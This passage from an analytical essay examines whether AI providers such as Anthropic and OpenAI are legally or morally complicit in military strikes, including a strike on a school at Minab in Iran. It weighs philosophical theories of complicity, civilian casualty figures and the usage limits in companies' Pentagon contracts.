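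Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company can also contribute to harm without the knowledge that criminal law requires. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who wrote the principles, explained in 2017 that contribution and direct linkage lie on a continuum. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it "could or should have known" about it, and how good its safeguards were. A provider could therefore count as contributing because it never asked how a customer treats civilians, even though the same ignorance might protect it from criminal liability.

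Companies find out about such harms through due diligence, which means assessing the risks, acting on them, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. In conflict, the UN's working group on business and human rights asks for "heightened" due diligence, where the company studies the conflict as well as its own effects on people. An AI provider would check the customer's record and assess whether faster targeting is likely to make the fighting worse. It would repeat the assessment as the war changed, and plan how to leave without creating new dangers, such as suddenly cutting off a hospital that relies on the same system.

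The five forms of supply fall roughly as follows.

- Downloadable weights (A) are at most directly linked in most cases, and even that is debatable if the army never dealt with the company. Releasing a model built for finding people to attack would be different.
- An ordinary account (B) is usually directly linked to unlawful harm in which the service played a part. It becomes contribution if credible reports connect the account with abuses and the seller carries on unchanged.
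- A standard model in an integrator's system (C) starts as directly linked, but moves more easily towards contribution, because the provider knows that the system is for targeting and can foresee the risks.
- A customised version (D) is contribution if the changes made the unlawful harm more likely, for instance by removing a refusal that would have stopped it.
- Tuning a targeting workflow (E) is contribution to any unlawful harm that the tuned workflow helps to produce. It would become causing only in extreme cases, such as an engineer choosing the targets.

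If Claude played no part in the Minab strike, Anthropic is not directly linked to those deaths. If Claude did play a part and the strike was unlawful, Anthropic is at least directly linked to the deaths, and could have contributed to them if it ignored foreseeable risks. Amodei's statement that he does not know is a weaker answer under the principles than in a criminal court, because the principles call for a company to try to find out.

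Civil-society groups want providers to face this kind of scrutiny. According to the June 2026 brief, permissive usage policies could be evidence of complicity. This is a weak argument in criminal law, because a loose policy does not prove that a company knew of a crime. It is a better argument under the Guiding Principles, where the quality of a company's safeguards helps determine whether it contributed to harm.

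Critics object that the principles are vague and that nobody enforces them. They are partly right about the vagueness. In 2017 a group of large banks concluded from the text that they would not normally contribute to harm by the clients they financed, and Ruggie had to tell them that they could. An AI company could just as easily make the same mistake, or claim to. Binding laws based on the principles do not fill the gap. The European Union's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence covers suppliers and distributors but not what customers do with a product.

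Pressure can work without a court ruling, as it did when Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli defence unit in 2025. But that depended on journalists finding out and on the company being willing to act. The closest equivalent to a complaints procedure is the network of national contact points under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which use the same three grades. The American contact point has traditionally been part of the State Department. A family from Minab could ask it to mediate with a provider, but the provider could decline.

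## Moral complicity and the arguments for supplying armed forces

A family from Minab may never find a court that will hear a case against an AI provider, but it can still ask whether the provider did wrong. Philosophers who write about complicity disagree on whether a helper must make any difference to a wrong to be complicit in it. The disagreement matters to providers because they can often say that refusing would have changed nothing.

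### Three accounts of complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it with others, each doing a part towards a shared end, even if their own part makes no difference to the outcome. His best-known example is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown. If only people who made a difference were accountable, hardly any of the airmen would be.

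Kutz's Complicity Principle holds each participant accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). Two of Kutz's examples resemble AI supply. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He may dislike the mines, but Kutz considers him a participant because he keeps working with the company. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university lab on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the project her funder is paying for.

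Pauer-Studer points out that people choose flattering descriptions of what they do. An AI company can say that it intends to sell document summaries, not to help win a war. Kutz would look for the description that best explains the company's behaviour, but Pauer-Studer thinks his test depends too much on psychology, because some people are good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether people's descriptions of their jobs are coherent, given the aims and rules of the institutions they work in. On either test, a company that adapts its model for classified intelligence work will find it hard to describe itself as just an ordinary seller.

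In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues that a killer and an accomplice both change what happens, but the accomplice does so through the killer. If a woman pays a hitman to shoot her rival, her payment helps to cause the death, though only the hitman is the killer. Help makes someone an accomplice only if it contributes to the crime. Someone who lends a burglar the tools he uses is an accomplice, even if the burglar could have got in without them. If the tools never reach the burglar, sending them may still be wrong, but it is not complicity in the burglary.

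A New Zealand case shows how the two views differ. Larkin overheard some men talking about robbing a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. He ran away when somebody else shouted that the police were coming. The appeal court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over. If he had arrived in time but still warned nobody and changed nothing, he would not be an accomplice on Gardner's account. Kutz would hold him responsible because he had committed himself to the crime by standing ready to help.

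Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin think that Kutz asks for too much. As Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise*, people can contribute to a project from outside without joining it. The United States could lend ships to Britain for its war against Germany without entering the war. A helper is complicit at the minimum level if three things are true:

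- she contributes voluntarily;
- she knows, or culpably fails to know, that she is contributing;
- she knows, or culpably fails to know, that the other person is doing wrong.

This gives her "a case to answer", and she may have a good answer. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible she was for her contribution, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can be merely potential. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives the example of a back-up assassin who never has to fire. It also writes the factors as a formula:

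blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose an air force bombs a clinic, and we score the badness of the attack at 100. A company knew what was happening, so its responsibility is 1, but it did not want the attack, so its shared purpose is 0. If it supplied an easily replaceable summarising tool, its contribution might be 0.05 and its blame 5. If its engineers had tuned the targeting workflow, its contribution might be 0.5 and its blame 50. If it had acted under duress or could not have known, its responsibility would be 0, and so would its blame.

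Nobody can measure these quantities, so the numbers show only how the factors interact. Oddly, the formula adds shared purpose without multiplying it by badness, so wanting a massacre adds no more blame than wanting a burglary, unless the value for shared purpose already reflects the difference. A review in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes the framework as "a bit clunky" but likely to help people think through their choices.

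### Anthropic and the Minab strike

Claude was part of Maven when missiles hit the school at Minab, but the public does not know whether Claude played any role in the strike. If the strike was wrongful, at least because the planners failed to check an old record, the three accounts lead to different conclusions depending on what Claude did.

| What Claude did | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin |
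|---|---|---|---|
| It helped to put the school on the target list | Complicit if Anthropic took part in the campaign | Complicit if Anthropic knew enough and cannot justify its help | A case to answer, if Anthropic knew or should have known enough |
| It was available as a back-up, but other software did the work | The same answer | Not complicit in this strike | At most a small, potential contribution |
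| It worked only on unrelated tasks, such as summarising supply records | The same answer | Not complicit in this strike | No contribution to this strike |

The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry could settle whether Anthropic was complicit in this strike on Gardner's view, but it matters much less on Kutz's, where the main question is whether Anthropic took part in the campaign at all. Amodei's February statement, in which he wrote of "our warfighters" and of using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", suggests that the company saw itself as more than a seller. But a company can support its country's armed forces without joining every operation they carry out.

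Kutz's account faces a difficulty because Anthropic's accountability depends largely on how the shared project is described. If the project is the defence of the United States, Anthropic is accountable for nearly everything the US military does, and so are the companies that cook its meals. If the project is the attack on one building, nobody at Anthropic took part. Kutz needs a way to choose between these descriptions.

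Kutz's account is most useful when many people each contribute a little. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, worries that responsibility is split among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, so that none of them is fully responsible for the killing. On Kutz's principle, an engineer who joined a targeting team could not escape responsibility by pointing out how small her part was.

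Lepora and Goodin's account suits most AI supply better, because a typical provider neither joins the attack nor stands completely apart from it. They also hold that people should have known only what they could have known. By that test, Anthropic's ignorance of the target files is excusable, but a failure to ask about Claude's role might not be.

### When the war itself is unjust

A provider can be morally complicit without being legally complicit, because an attack can be wrong even if it complies with every rule of humanitarian law. How often lawful attacks are wrong depends on who is right in a dispute between the philosophers Michael Walzer and Jeff McMahan.

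In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer defends the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight. Governments decide to go to war, while soldiers usually fight because law, loyalty or fear leaves them little choice. Once the war begins, each side's soldiers threaten the other's. A pilot who bombs a barracks therefore does no wrong by killing the sailors inside, even if his government had no right to start the war.

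In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan rejects the view that soldiers on both sides of a war are equally legitimate targets. A person who fights back against a mugger does not lose her right to life just because she threatens him. Similarly, a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to make himself a legitimate target. The invader may have an excuse, because his government lied to him or forced him to fight, but that does not make his fighting permissible. McMahan nevertheless thinks the law should treat both sides equally for now. Almost every army believes its cause is just, so a law that protected only the just side would protect hardly anyone.

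McMahan's view greatly increases the number of wrongs to which a supplier might contribute. If the American campaign against Iran was unjust, killing Iranian sailors in a naval barracks was generally wrong, and a provider whose model helped find the barracks contributed to that wrong. Anthropic would then have to answer for any help Claude gave with strikes on military targets and for any part it played at Minab. Supplying the victim of an invasion would be different, because the defenders would generally be justified in killing invading soldiers.

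Walzer's view seems somewhat more lenient towards suppliers, because if the pilot does no wrong by bombing the barracks, nobody can be complicit in that killing. But Walzer still considers starting an unjust war a grave wrong, and a supplier can contribute to it. His reasons for being lenient towards soldiers also apply poorly to companies. An AI company is not conscripted, can take legal advice before it signs a contract, and ordinarily loses revenue if it refuses, while a soldier who refuses may go to prison.

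A company that the government forced to supply a model would be closer to a conscript, and on Lepora and Goodin's account less responsible for what followed. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to drop its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the government direct industry for national defence.

A provider can object that it is in no position to judge wars, since it may sign a contract years before a war starts and the war may mix just and unjust aims. For example, American strikes on Iranian launchers that were firing at civilians in the Gulf states could have been justified even if the campaign as a whole was not. A provider may therefore have good reason to be unsure, but that doesn't justify assuming that its own government is right. At most one side in a war can normally be in the right, so suppliers that always trust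 their own governments will, taken together, be wrong at least half the time. A provider also only has to decide whether to continue its support once a particular war has begun and the arguments for and against it are public.

### "If we refuse, another company will"

The replacement argument is probably the most common defence of supplying armies. It runs as follows.

1. If one provider refuses to supply an armed force, another will supply a model that is about as good.
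2. The force will therefore carry out the same strikes either way.
3. Supplying a model is wrong only if it leads to more wrongful killing than refusing would.
4. So supplying the model is not wrong.

There is some evidence for the first premise. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and xAI's Grok was already available inside Maven. Anthropic itself made replacement easier, because Amodei promised to help arrange "a smooth transition to another provider" if the Pentagon dropped the company. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that nearly all the people interviewed at AI firms raised ethics, but none called the military's use of AI an absolute deal-breaker. One said that the firm would probably draw the line at building "things of a uniquely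 military capability". The study concludes that ethical concerns are unlikely to limit the Pentagon's access to commercial technology much.

But the Pentagon needed months after its break with Anthropic to move its work to other models, so a refusal can matter for that long, which may be longer than the war. OpenAI's agreement also followed only one refusal, so it does not show what the Pentagon would have done if every leading provider had refused the same use.

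The third premise is the weakest. Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that someone else would have sold the weapons. The dealer's sales replace those his competitors would have made, and he treats the two as cancelling out. But he has to answer for his own sales in a way that he does not for theirs. He can use his competitors' sales to justify his own only if he sells in order to prevent theirs. Hardly any arms dealer does that, because dealers sell to make money and mention their competitors when they are criticised.

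A follower of Kutz might object that Gardner has not found a real causal difference. If a murderer wears a borrowed red shirt instead of his own green one, the lender has changed a detail of the murder but has not helped to cause it. Perhaps replacing one company's summaries with another's is the same kind of change. This objection does not excuse the provider, because Kutz would conclude that accomplices can be accountable without causing anything. Lepora and Goodin would reduce the provider's blame but not remove it, since a contribution that others could easily replace is less central to the wrong.

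The argument would also excuse too many people. Bruno Tesch could have said the SS would find another pesticide dealer, and a hitman can say his client would hire somebody else. If every company in a market can use this excuse, none does wrong by supplying a massacre, even though together they make it possible.

### Staying in order to restrain the customer

A provider may say that its replacement would be worse, because a less careful company would remove safeguards or never warn about old data. This is a much better argument, and it contradicts the claim that refusing makes no difference. By Gardner's test, a provider that stays to prevent something worse should be willing to hand the contract to a more careful competitor. If it would fight to keep the contract, preventing something worse is probably not its main reason for staying.

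Lepora and Goodin's book begins with a harder version of this problem, which Lepora faced in a poor country at war. A young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether this made her complicit in any rapes he went on to commit. Her answer could protect his victims from disease but did nothing to stop him. Software that warns planners about nearby civilians raises a similar question if the campaign it serves is wrong.

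Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity is sometimes the right choice on balance. They discuss the aid organisations that worked in the Rwandan refugee camps in 1994. Perpetrators of the genocide controlled many of those camps, so food meant for refugees also helped sustain killers. The review of their book gives Oskar Schindler as a clearer example, since he contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. People can judge Schindler's compromise partly by the lives he saved, and a provider that claims to be a restraining influence also needs to show what its influence has achieved.

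Anthropic lost its contract because it insisted on two limits, which suggests that its commitment to them was sincere, but it had limited influence over its customer. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making AI more reliable for fully autonomous weapons. Palantir added functions to Maven that check for inconsistent intelligence, which suggests that suppliers can improve a system from inside, but it added them after the children at Minab had died.

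Staying is easiest to justify when the provider can name a specific harm it is preventing and would leave if it failed to prevent it. A provider with no condition for leaving can use the hope of future influence to excuse any amount of present help.

### Leaving the use of force to elected governments

Even if companies are responsible for what they supply, someone might argue that they should not decide what a democracy's army may do. This deference argument has three steps.

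1. An elected government answers to voters and courts for its use of force, and a company does not.
2. A company that forbids its government to use a model in ways the law allows takes part of that decision for itself.
3. So companies should supply their own government's forces for any lawful use.

Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and that Anthropic has never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". But he refused to drop two general limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

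The argument is strong because so few companies can build the most capable models. If three or four chief executives could switch off an army's planning software whenever they disliked an operation, they would have a veto that no voter gave them. An enemy might also try to influence them. Most people who welcomed Anthropic's refusal would be less pleased if a company cut off an army defending its country because the chief executive sympathised with the invader.

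However, the second premise does not distinguish governing from declining to sell. A printing company that refuses to print a government's leaflets has not taken over the government's communications. The government can hire another printer, buy a press or ask the legislature for a law that compels companies to print. A published limit in a contract is similar, because the government knows about it before signing and can plan accordingly. Cutting off a service during a battle is a much greater interference, because the army has no time to adapt.

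The conclusion also does not follow easily from the first premise. Soldiers owe their government more obedience than companies do, yet even a soldier must refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and it would be strange if a software supplier had to be more obedient. The words "any lawful use" do not resolve this objection, because the government usually judges for itself what is lawful, and a company that always accepted its customer's judgment would rarely find a reason to stop. On Minab, for example, the White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's finding while the Pentagon's own inquiry remained secret.

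Elections also give no say to the people on the other side of a war. An Iranian parent cannot vote in the United States and seldom has a case that an American court would hear. Anyone who agrees with McMahan that an unjust war wrongs the soldiers it kills will not accept that American voters can authorise killing them. The deference argument is therefore a good reason for a company not to supervise individual targets on the basis of its own politics, but a weak reason to continue supplying the armed forces after credible evidence shows that a unit is attacking civilians.

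### The duty not to leave one's own side undefended

Refusing to supply armed forces can also be wrong. If a country's companies refuse to supply its army and an aggressor attacks with the help of AI, people may die whom those companies could have helped to protect. Amodei begins his statement with this concern, writing of the "existential importance" of AI to the defence of democracies. Someone who believes that defensive wars can be just will find it hard to dismiss a duty to supply the army. Most people now admire the contribution in Lepora and Goodin's example of the ships for Britain.

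The duty is strongest for work that is mainly defensive, such as detecting incoming missiles or translating an invader's communications. It is much weaker for helping to choose targets in a war that the provider's own government started without facing an imminent attack. But one general-purpose model can do both kinds of work. An army that practises with a model in peacetime to deter an enemy will have the same model available if its leaders start a war they should not start.

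A provider also can't easily combine this duty with the replacement argument, because refusing leaves nobody undefended if another company would immediately supply an equally good model. A provider whose refusal would leave the country exposed is hard to replace, so its contribution to any wrongful strike is also larger.

Choosing which side to defend also takes moral judgment. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company that judges customers' political connections cannot claim to be unable to judge their conduct.

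### Does better analysis spare civilians?

The third argument for supplying armies is the most attractive, because it presents the provider's help as a way of saving lives.

1. An armed force will carry out about the same strikes with or without a model.
2. A good model makes it easier to notice civilians and protected sites.
3. The force will change its plans when the model finds them.
4. So supplying the model reduces civilian deaths.

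Minab shows why this is plausible. Software that compared the main database with the analyst's unshared 2019 note could have warned the planners. People get tired when they check hundreds of files, while a model can check every file the same way.

The Pentagon says it has built tools for this purpose. According to Shoker and Dorsey, its annual report describes a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. During an Army exercise, AskSage reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about a target's civilian surroundings by 97 per cent. Staff could use the time saved to check many more targets or to check each one more thoroughly.

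However, the figure measures speed, not how often the assistant was right or whether anyone cancelled a strike because of it. It also comes from an exercise, where nobody can count lives saved, and no outsider has verified it. Shoker and Dorsey reasonably ask why the military was not already using such tools if they protect civilians.

The deaths in Iran are the main evidence on the other side. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, published findings in June 2026 on 1,000 incidents of harm across 14 countries. It documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the campaign, according to Shoker and Dorsey. That makes it hard to believe AI made the campaign safe for civilians. But it does not show that AI made the campaign more dangerous, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died without AI.

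The number of deaths is uncertain, and the proportion of civilians among them is even more so. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* reports that the group Human Rights Activists in Iran counted at least 3,636 dead, of whom 1,701 were civilians, 1,221 were military personnel and 714 were of unconfirmed status. Civilians therefore made up between 47 and 66 per cent of the recorded deaths, depending on how many of those 714 were civilians. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026) puts the civilian share at only 13.5 per cent. People arguing over whether the strikes were precise can find support for either position, since Hengaw's figures suggest much greater precision than HRANA's.

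NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* puts the civilian toll at 1,030 to 2,362. It attributes the uncertainty to an internet blackout, restrictions on journalists and the condition of the bodies, about 40 per cent of which could not be identified at first. The close match between Airwars' figure and HRANA's provides less confirmation than it appears to, because the later counts may partly share the same records. The two groups had worked together earlier in the war, and the death toll in Human Rights Activists in Iran, CIVIC and Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) came from Human Rights Activists in Iran.

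Official figures probably won't settle the matter. The war correspondent Azmat Khan says the Pentagon still obscures and misrepresents civilian deaths, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026). Shoker and Dorsey cite a later Airwars investigation that found a gap between the Pentagon's claims of precision and the harm it acknowledges.

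Airwars' count works out at about 42 civilian deaths a day, compared with a reported average of 300 a day, mentioned by Shoker and Dorsey, during the "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq in 2003. The two wars differ in too many respects to credit AI with the lower figure. In Iraq, American and British troops also invaded on the ground and fought their way through cities, and weapons have changed in many ways besides AI since 2003.

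Changes within the Pentagon also make it hard to blame AI for the deaths in Iran. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for reducing civilian harm that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database while developing its AI assistant.

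The military adopted faster targeting software while it was cutting the staff who protected civilians. Some of the deaths in Iran may be due to the software, some to the cuts, and many to neither. If officials made the cuts because they expected AI to do the work, the cuts are arguably an effect of AI too. Zhang (2026) makes that connection in the headline *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, but the timing alone does not show that officials cut the jobs for that reason.

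Airwars' total also includes Israeli strikes, and strikes in which AI may have played no part. To isolate the effect of a model, researchers would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without it, under the same rules and in the same war, and have someone independent count the dead. Shoker and Dorsey fairly describe the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties as poor and contested. The evidence that AI increases them is not much better.

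Another problem with the argument's first premise is that a faster staff may attack more targets. Suppose that an army without AI attacks 100 sites and wrongly hits civilians at five of them. With AI, it makes this mistake at only one site in a hundred, but it attacks 1,000 sites and so wrongly hits civilians at ten. The number of mistaken strikes has doubled even though each strike is safer. These numbers are invented, but the increase in pace is real. Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces carried out more strikes on Iran in 100 hours than in the first six months of the war against Islamic State. A defender could reply that a faster campaign may save lives by ending sooner. That is possible, but it would need its own evidence, and the army might keep finding new targets.

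Supplying the model could still be wrong even if it reduced civilian deaths. McMahan argues that an unjust war wrongs the soldiers it kills, however precisely it is fought. A government that expects few civilian deaths may also be more willing to start a war. But if a war is going to happen anyway, reducing civilian deaths is a very good reason to supply the model, provided the model actually reduces them.

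The argument is therefore much stronger for software that looks for civilians than for software that looks for targets. It also depends on planners acting on the warnings. A provider that relies on this argument should ask its customer how many strikes planners changed or called off because of the model.

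## Which uses a provider should refuse

A provider that agrees to supply an army still has to decide which uses it will refuse. Companies call such a refusal a red line, and they can set one in a published policy, a contract or the software. Four American providers negotiated over these limits with the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026 and agreed to quite different terms.

### The limits now in force

Anthropic is stricter with ordinary customers than with governments. Its *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude for battlefield management and for weapons work, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. But Anthropic may agree to different terms with a government if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. In 2024 these exceptions were narrow. *Expanding access to Claude for government* let selected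 agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as early warning of military activity, but kept the ban on designing or using weapons.

By February 2026 Anthropic was publicly listing only the government uses it prohibited. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supports all lawful national-security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

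OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording OpenAI published is looser. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is weaker than a ban on full autonomy. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* makes a similar point about the first announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

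OpenAI also says that its contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that this is wrong under long-standing American contract law. The contract's published wording gives this argument some support. The testing requirement for autonomous systems cites a dated Pentagon directive, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy.

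OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety software, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not provide. Keeping the model in the cloud is a real obstacle to such weapons, but a drone with a working data link could in principle receive commands from a model there.

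On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". He pointed out that shutting out those agencies would seem to keep OpenAI's tools away from urgent intelligence work on the war. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

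xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Google followed in April. Its contract is classified, but Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites an anonymous source for an understanding that the models should not serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports. A company with no veto that must loosen its safeguards on request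 has stated an intention more than it has drawn a red line.

### Who sets the limits

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted. The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to extend these deals across its classified networks and asked that the models be available for all lawful purposes.

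Amodei refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, on which courts have since split. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day, and the bombing of Iran began within hours. On 1 May the Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven companies but not Anthropic (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. He added that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

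The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do with software, and that a supplier should not add restrictions of its own. Anthropic replied that the law has gaps. For example, the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life.

The two sides were closer on the principle than their quarrel suggests. Amodei told CBS that in the long run Congress, rather than a private company, should decide such questions, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress acts, which could take a long time, since Axios found in late April that it was far from passing any limits on military AI.

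This argument about gaps applies much better to surveillance than to killing. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to verify their targets. The gap is that no one outside the armed forces can apply those rules during a war.

### Red lines and unlawful strikes

The phrase "all lawful purposes" is more relevant to complicity than either of Anthropic's two exceptions. A commander who uses a model to bomb a working clinic has an unlawful purpose, so his use is outside the terms of any contract containing that phrase, though neither exception covers it. The table compares four uses of a model.

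| Use of the model | Does it cross one of Anthropic's two lines? | Is there an unlawful killing? |
|---|---|---|
| A staff picks out clinics to destroy, and a commander approves each strike | No | Yes |
| Planners rely on an old record and hit a school, after human approval | No | Yes, at least through failure to take precautions |
| An autonomous boat sinks an enemy warship far from any civilian | Yes | Not necessarily |
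| An agency maps Americans' movements from purchased data | Yes | No |

Amodei accepted the result in the second row when Bloomberg asked him about Minab in June.

Shoker and Dorsey think the companies' red lines set "a remarkably low bar". They argue that by concentrating on extreme cases, such as weapons with no human involved, companies improve their reputations and draw attention away from the decision-support systems they are helping to build now.

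Anthropic's statements support the point about the low bar. The company said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission, and Amodei told CBS that it accepted 98 or 99 per cent of the military's uses. If a limit has never affected a mission, it has not reduced the provider's contribution to one. The exceptions did nothing to protect people from the first 13,000 strikes on Iran, though they may have discouraged some requests and could matter a great deal later, when armed forces want models to run weapons by themselves.

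The criticism is less fair about the purpose of the lines. Anthropic justified them on grounds other than avoiding complicity in unlawful strikes, and those grounds have to be judged separately.

The limit on autonomous weapons exists because Amodei considers today's models too unpredictable to select and attack targets alone, not because he opposes such weapons in principle. This is sensible, but an unreliable model can also leave the word "school" out of a summary. The company's willingness to help with targeting at all therefore depends on a person catching the mistake.

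The limit on surveillance protects the democratic rights of Americans. Amodei expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit does not protect a family in Minab.

Anthropic also does not want to approve or reject particular military operations, and it is right not to, for the reasons that make deferring to elected governments attractive. But a company can set conditions on whole classes of use without reviewing any operation, as Anthropic's two existing limits do. A rule about which units it will build targeting tools for, or what checks must follow a model's suggestion, would not be a more intrusive kind of condition.

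### "A human makes the final decision"

Companies rely heavily on human approval, and how much protection it gives depends on what the person approving a strike has time to do and what evidence is available. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, about one every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of the time available.

Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people worked in parallel and could have examined fixed sites weeks before the war. It is more useful to calculate how many people the checks would need. If we assume that a proper check takes one person 30 minutes, 1,000 targets a day would need 500 person-hours, or 63 people who each spend eight hours on nothing else. The average over the first 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which would need 22 people.

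The US military could have assigned 63 people to the task, so the calculation does not show that the strikes went unchecked, which some critics of fast targeting assume. For the same reason, the military can hardly claim that its own pace made checking infeasible. The calculation also helps gauge the staff cuts at Central Command. At 30 minutes a target, a civilian-harm team of ten could review 160 targets in an eight-hour day, and a team of one could review 16. Ordinary targeting analysts also check targets, so those the team could not reach did not necessarily go unexamined.

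The reported figures from Gaza are more damaging because they describe the time spent on each target, not the average gap between strikes. At 20 seconds a name, a soldier could review a list of 37,000 in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, it would take 18,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for nine people. Unless somebody had already checked each name carefully, a soldier could confirm very little in 20 seconds.

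This kind of arithmetic does not measure the quality of the evidence. A reviewer could have spent thirty minutes with the outdated military record on Minab without finding the school, while two minutes with a recent satellite photograph might have been enough to raise the alarm. Reviewers need extra time less than they need a source that the software did not use.

Shoker and Dorsey also warn that decision-support systems reduce a complicated judgment to a score or prediction that looks authoritative, so it steers commanders even when they have time to think. For example, a commander who sees "0.93" beside a building may not ask what the number measures.

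Anthropic's Usage Policy already sets a fuller standard for human review, though not for war. When a business uses Claude to help decide on a loan or a job application, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it. It would be odd to require less careful review for a missile strike. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic ever asked the Pentagon to meet the same standard.

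### Limits drawn from the thresholds

A provider reduces its risk of complicity by contributing less to unlawful strikes or by acting on what it learns about them. Four limits follow from this, and the table shows how far each applies to the five forms of supply.

| Limit | (A) Downloadable weights | (B) Commercial account | (C) Integrator's system | (D) Customised version | (E) Provider's engineers |
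|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tailored targeting work for units that systematically break the law | Only if the provider helps adapt the model | Only if the provider gives special help | Through the integrator's contract | Yes | Yes |
| No target nomination without time and data for checking | Only as a licence term | Yes, but hard to enforce | Through the integrator's contract | Yes | Yes |
| No removal of safeguards without legal review | Only before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
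| Suspension after defined notice | No | Yes, unless a reseller controls access | If the contract allows it | If the contract allows it | Yes |

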